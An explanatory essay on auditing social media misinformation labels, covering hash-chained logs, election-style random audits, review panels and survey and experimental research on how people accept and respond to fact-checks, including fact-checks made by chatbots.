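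A chain of cryptographic hashes can show whether anyone has altered the log. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Image-matching hashes, like those in Meta's banks, often tolerate small differences.

Each log entry would include the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes entry 501, whose hash then no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. A company that controls the entire log could still recalculate every hash, so it would have to publish the latest hash regularly somewhere it doesn't control, such as with a regulator and several newspapers.

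In Georgia, an election official posts a single hash of the file of machine totals on X, so anyone can later check that the state has not changed the file. In 2024 the official posted it on 15 November, the day after staff rolled the dice for the audit draw. Posting it before the draw would be safer, because someone who knows which entries the auditors will check could correct them before the hash is posted.

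Hashes cannot show that an entry was never made, as with the instruction missing from Grok's published prompts. Election officials check for missing records during the canvass by comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters. A platform could print a log entry number on every label so that any reader can look up the entry. If a researcher collected 59 labels at random from users' screens and found all of them in the log, that would be strong evidence that fewer than 5% of labels were missing from it.

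### Who sits on the panel

The panel is the weakest part of the comparison. A paper ballot nearly always settles how somebody voted, and two people from rival parties will read it the same way. Disputed claims have no such record to check, so a verdict depends partly on who sits on the panel.

If a panel misjudges one claim in ten, even a perfect labeling system would get 59 approvals in a row only about once in 500 attempts, and its measured error rate would be about 10%. Auditors therefore have to measure the panel's accuracy too. They can mix in claims with settled answers, such as invented quotations and doctored photographs, and send some claims to a second panel to see how often the two agree. If panels disagree on a fifth of claims, no audit can show that a system's error rate is below 1%.

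Panels can also include people from opposing sides. In Georgia, two election workers read each ballot, and if they can't agree on what the voter meant, the ballot goes to a review panel usually made up of party appointees. The Carter Center's observers saw no such disputes in 2024, partly because most ballots were machine-printed. Panels that review labels would be much busier, so they need a rule for what happens when their members disagree.

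Suppose panels with equal numbers from each side audit 200 labels. Majorities find 150 labels right and 10 wrong, and the panels split evenly on the other 40. If the auditors ignore the splits, the error rate is 10 in 160, or about 6%. If they count each split as a mistake, it is 25%. The platform would prefer the lower figure and its critics the higher one, so the auditors should publish both, list the disputed labels, and report whose posts they are on. If 35 of the 40 disputed labels are on posts from one party's supporters, either the system is biased or that party's panellists are defending their own side, and readers can look at the listed posts and judge.

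A side could also abuse its seats by rejecting every label on its own politicians, much as raters on X blocked accurate notes about the Los Angeles vote count. A panellist can call a claim "arguable" without looking foolish, unlike a party observer who insists that a clearly marked Biden ballot is a Trump ballot. The claims with settled answers help because auditors can drop any panellist, from either side, who keeps getting them wrong. The narrower questions that suit appeals, such as whether the post made the claim at all, also help.

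Election officials also know in advance what to do if an audit fails. They count every ballot, and the new count decides the winner. Nobody can judge 17 million labels again, but wrong labels often share a cause, such as one bad fact-check that the software has matched to thousands of posts, or a threshold that is too low. Before drawing the sample, a platform could commit to suspending any rule or fact-check found to have caused errors, and to withholding account penalties based on it until a new sample passes.

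## What experiments show about the procedures people accept

People might reject a labeling system's labels even if the system passes a strict audit. Researchers, mostly in the United States, have tested what makes people accept them. Some measure whether readers believe a label, some whether it stops them from sharing a post, and some whether they think the people or software behind it should be deciding at all. The same label can get different results on different measures.

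### Who people want to decide

*Journalistic interventions matter* (Jia and Lee, 2024) surveyed 1,003 American adults in March 2022 about how effective they thought fact-checking labels from different sources were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Labels from independent fact-checkers averaged 4.24, news media 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A person's party mattered more than the label's source, and Republicans rated all four kinds lower than Democrats did. The survey did not measure how labels affect people's beliefs.

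People usually accept a label they agree with, so a better test of legitimacy is what they think when they disagree. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults in the summer of 2023. Each participant read descriptions of 20 imaginary panels that decided whether posts were "harmfully misleading", then rated each panel's legitimacy assuming it had made a decision the participant disagreed with. The lay panels in this table have three members, and none of the panels discuss their cases.

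| Who decides | Average legitimacy rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Lay panel balanced by party | 3.6 |
| Lay panel representative of the country | 3.4 |
| Lay panel of the platform's users | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

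Participants rated the head of the company no higher than a coin flip as a way to settle disputes about the truth. They rated an algorithm only slightly higher, although the survey predates the chatbots that now check claims on X. Earlier research on algorithms was mixed. *SoK* (2022), a review of content moderation research, lists one study in which people thought human moderators were fairer and less biased than algorithms, and another in which they thought the opposite.

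Participants rated lay panels much higher after several design changes. Ratings rose when panels grew from three members to 30, when members had to take a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when members could discuss the content. A nationally representative panel with all these features scored about 4.2, level with the subject experts. Expanding a panel further, to 3,000 members, did not raise its rating.

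Even Republicans rated subject experts and fact-checkers above every three-member lay panel. But they rated the improved lay panels above the best expert ones, while Democrats still preferred the experts and independents rated the two about the same. This gives some support to Meta's decision to replace its American fact-checkers with users. However, Community Notes raters take no knowledge test and normally vote without discussing a note, so the system lacks two of the features of the lay panels Republicans preferred.

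Panels of 30 also take a lot of time. If each member spent ten minutes on a case, hearing the 120,000 appeals that Facebook received in Europe in the second half of 2025 would take 600,000 person-hours. Auditing 59 randomly drawn labels would take fewer than 300. A platform could realistically use its most widely accepted panel for audits, and perhaps for the few fact-checks that produce the most labels, but not for ordinary appeals.

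### The decision matters more than the decider

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of liking its result. They chose nine contested Facebook posts, three of them possible misinformation, and showed American Facebook users four moderation decisions each. The researchers randomly chose whether each post had been removed or left up, and whether the decision had supposedly been made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 93 participants.

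Legitimacy scores could vary by 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Scores were about 7.4 points higher when people completely agreed with a decision than when they completely disagreed, four times the largest difference between procedures.

Tom Tyler's research on legal authorities suggests that a fair procedure makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept. Pan and colleagues found no sign of this, because the advantage of expert panels was about as large among people who liked the decision as among people who did not. With 93 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The participants were also judging the removal of other people's posts, and someone whose own post is labeled may care more about procedure.

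Half of the participants who called the expert panel the most trustworthy mentioned its training or knowledge, but only 8% of those who called it the most impartial mentioned its independence from the platform. People might therefore accept well-qualified reviewers whom a company can dismiss as readily as reviewers it cannot, although only the second arrangement protects against capture.

About half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four, but a third thought it was the least trustworthy. Some supported it only on certain conditions, such as having somebody check its decisions or letting people appeal to a human.

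### Appeals that do not feel fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on automated moderation decisions that went against the user. None of the appeal designs it tested made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal at all.

The appeals suggest why. In them, people argued that the decision was wrong, but they also objected to automation, to the inconsistency of the whole system, and to the goal of moderating content. An appeal form that reopens one decision can't address these broader objections.

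*Labeling Misinformation Isn’t Enough. Here’s What Platforms Need to Do Next* reports on two studies that the nonprofit Partnership on AI ran with 34 participants around the time of the 2020 US election. Almost half of the participants reacted to labels with scepticism or outrage. All of them were Republicans or independents, and they usually complained that private platforms should not rate the accuracy of users' posts. One man belonged to a Facebook group called "Partly False Information", whose members mocked the labels.

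One woman complained instead that Facebook had wrongly labeled two of her posts. The first was a meme she considered an obvious joke. The second was a false post she had shared as a warning, adding, "this is why you need to fact-check." She was angry with the platform and distrusted its corrections afterwards. A reviewer who read her comment could have quickly settled the second case, but could not have helped the man in the mocking group.

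As Tyler's research on courts suggested, a chance to speak may also be worth little without some sign that anybody is listening. For *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran nine workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed, including Black and Indigenous users, LGBTQ+ users and artists. The participants' designs called for representation, better communication and compassion. The researchers also cite a study of software that divided goods among people. Being able to contest the result made it seem fairer, because people came to see that no division could satisfy everyone, but they would learn nothing comparable from contesting a "False" label.

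Appeals can be worth having even if they don't make people feel better, because they help platforms find and correct mistakes. *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for platform safety staff, says that people who appeal usually sincerely believe they broke no rule and care enough to contest the decision. Appeals are therefore a good place to look for errors, though they don't show the overall error rate.

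That benefit depends on the platform fixing the cause. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues recount that many of them appealed, but Facebook changed its process only after they went to the press. More recently, Carolina Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* found similar frustration among activists, sex educators and others whose posts or accounts the two platforms had removed, and reported worrying loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals.

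### Whether readers believe the label

Warning labels can work even on people who don't trust the fact-checkers behind them. Cameron Martel and David Rand showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans, half of whom saw fact-checkers' warnings on the false ones. Glauser reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the warnings reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, they still reduced sharing by more than 16%. Meta's fact-checking labels could therefore still have been working even if Zuckerberg was right that the fact-checkers had destroyed trust.

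Wrong labels are harmful because people go along with labels so readily. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, and some saw or could choose to see fact-checks by ChatGPT. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, mainly by persuading people that true headlines were true, while ChatGPT's did not raise it.

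ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by nine. These belief changes come from only six headlines, and ChatGPT 3.5, the model used, is long out of date.

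Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but people still follow a model when it is wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots built on GPT-5.1, which searched the web and used fact-checking sites where possible. The bots correctly labeled 80–91% of true headlines. Participants rated their trust in a headline from 1 to 5 before and after questioning a bot about it. The researchers assigned the bots in one experiment and let participants choose one in the other.

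| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, assigned bot | Change in trust, chosen bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a correct verdict increased it. Researchers call this loss of trust in accurate content the tainted truth effect. Missing labels can also do harm through the implied truth effect, in which readers believe a false post because it has no label.

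The exact sizes in the table are uncertain. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without talking to a bot, so some participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. The bots also did not make mistakes at random, and probably made them on headlines that were harder to judge.

When the researchers assigned the bots, the cautious verdict "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63, about two-thirds as much as "False" did. But it raised trust in them by 0.19 when participants chose their bot. A notice such as "Fact-checkers are reviewing this claim", posted while the author responds, would probably do less damage than "False". A platform would still have to test the wording, especially since ChatGPT's uncertain verdicts in the older experiment made people more likely to believe false headlines.

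Studies cited by He and colleagues found that labels worked better when they gave more detail or explained how they were produced, though He and colleagues consider the effect of design small. This fits the finding that readers trust a Community Note more than a flag without an explanation. But a language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong verdict too, so an explanation from software deserves less trust unless it links to evidence that readers can check.

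### Bias, and accusations of bias

The GPT-5.1 experiments used two bots with deliberate political slants. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart, and participants saw lists of examples beforehand. Given a choice, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the bot that matched their politics.

Yet the slant had little effect on whether people accepted a verdict. The main exception was for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Correct verdicts on these raised trust less when the participant also saw the bot as politically distant. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

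An explicit warning of bias seems to do more damage. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers led some participants to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which made it less persuasive when it addressed their misconceptions. This happened whether or not the misconception suited their party. The partisan split over Grok's verdicts that Renault and colleagues found may have a similar cause.

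Someone who wants to weaken a label may therefore do better to attack the labeler than to dispute the facts. A public record of decisions is a partial defence, because it lets outsiders check whether an accusation of bias is true. Without one, readers have to decide whom to believe and will often believe their own side.

### Whether readers share the post

Belief and sharing do not always change together. In the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment, one group said which headlines they believed and another said which they would share. When ChatGPT wrongly called true headlines false, belief in them fell, but DeVerna and colleagues reported no significant drop in willingness to share them. When it correctly confirmed true headlines, willingness to share them rose by 11 points, but belief did not change significantly. When it was unsure about false headlines, willingness to share them rose by 10 points.

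People's behaviour can also contradict their stated preferences about who should decide. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation among Republicans*, Hegemann put 1,450 Republicans into a simulated social media feed where they could react to true and false political statements. Hegemann concluded in an article for LSE (2025) that fact-checks worked on them, especially when AI did the checking. A study cited by He and colleagues found that AI labels worked better than others on people with little trust in news organisations. But Martel and colleagues cite research in which labels attributed to AI were less effective than those attributed to the public, so a platform should not assume that software will persuade people who distrust fact-checkers.

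Most of these results come from people who knew they were taking part in a study and had nothing to lose by their answers. Someone who has already shared a post with friends, or who earns money from it, may be less willing to accept a label on it.

### Pleasing people and correcting errors

People can approve of a procedure that does not reduce mistakes. In the survey by Martel and colleagues, respondents rated most panels higher if their members held discussions, but the researchers note that evidence is mixed on whether discussion improves a group's judgment. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,936 Americans each used one of 54 versions of a form to report posts. They thought the process was more transparent when the form included the platform's guidelines. That is a good reason to include the guidelines,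 but it does not show that moderators would then make better decisions.

Conversely, some safeguards help people who never find out. If Meta had taken the Colombian police cartoon out of its image bank after the first few successful appeals, many people would have been spared a wrongful removal without knowing it. Random audits likewise mainly help people who never receive a wrong label. A company that chose its procedures by surveying users would probably pay for panel discussions before audits.

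Platforms could measure acceptance and accuracy together. Facebook receives about 20,000 appeals a month in Europe, and could assign some of them at random to a single reviewer, a panel that discusses the case or a panel that votes without discussion. Authors would then say how fairly Facebook had treated them, and a separate panel that did not know the results would judge how many decisions were right. The answers from authors who lost would be the most useful, because most winners would be satisfied with any procedure.
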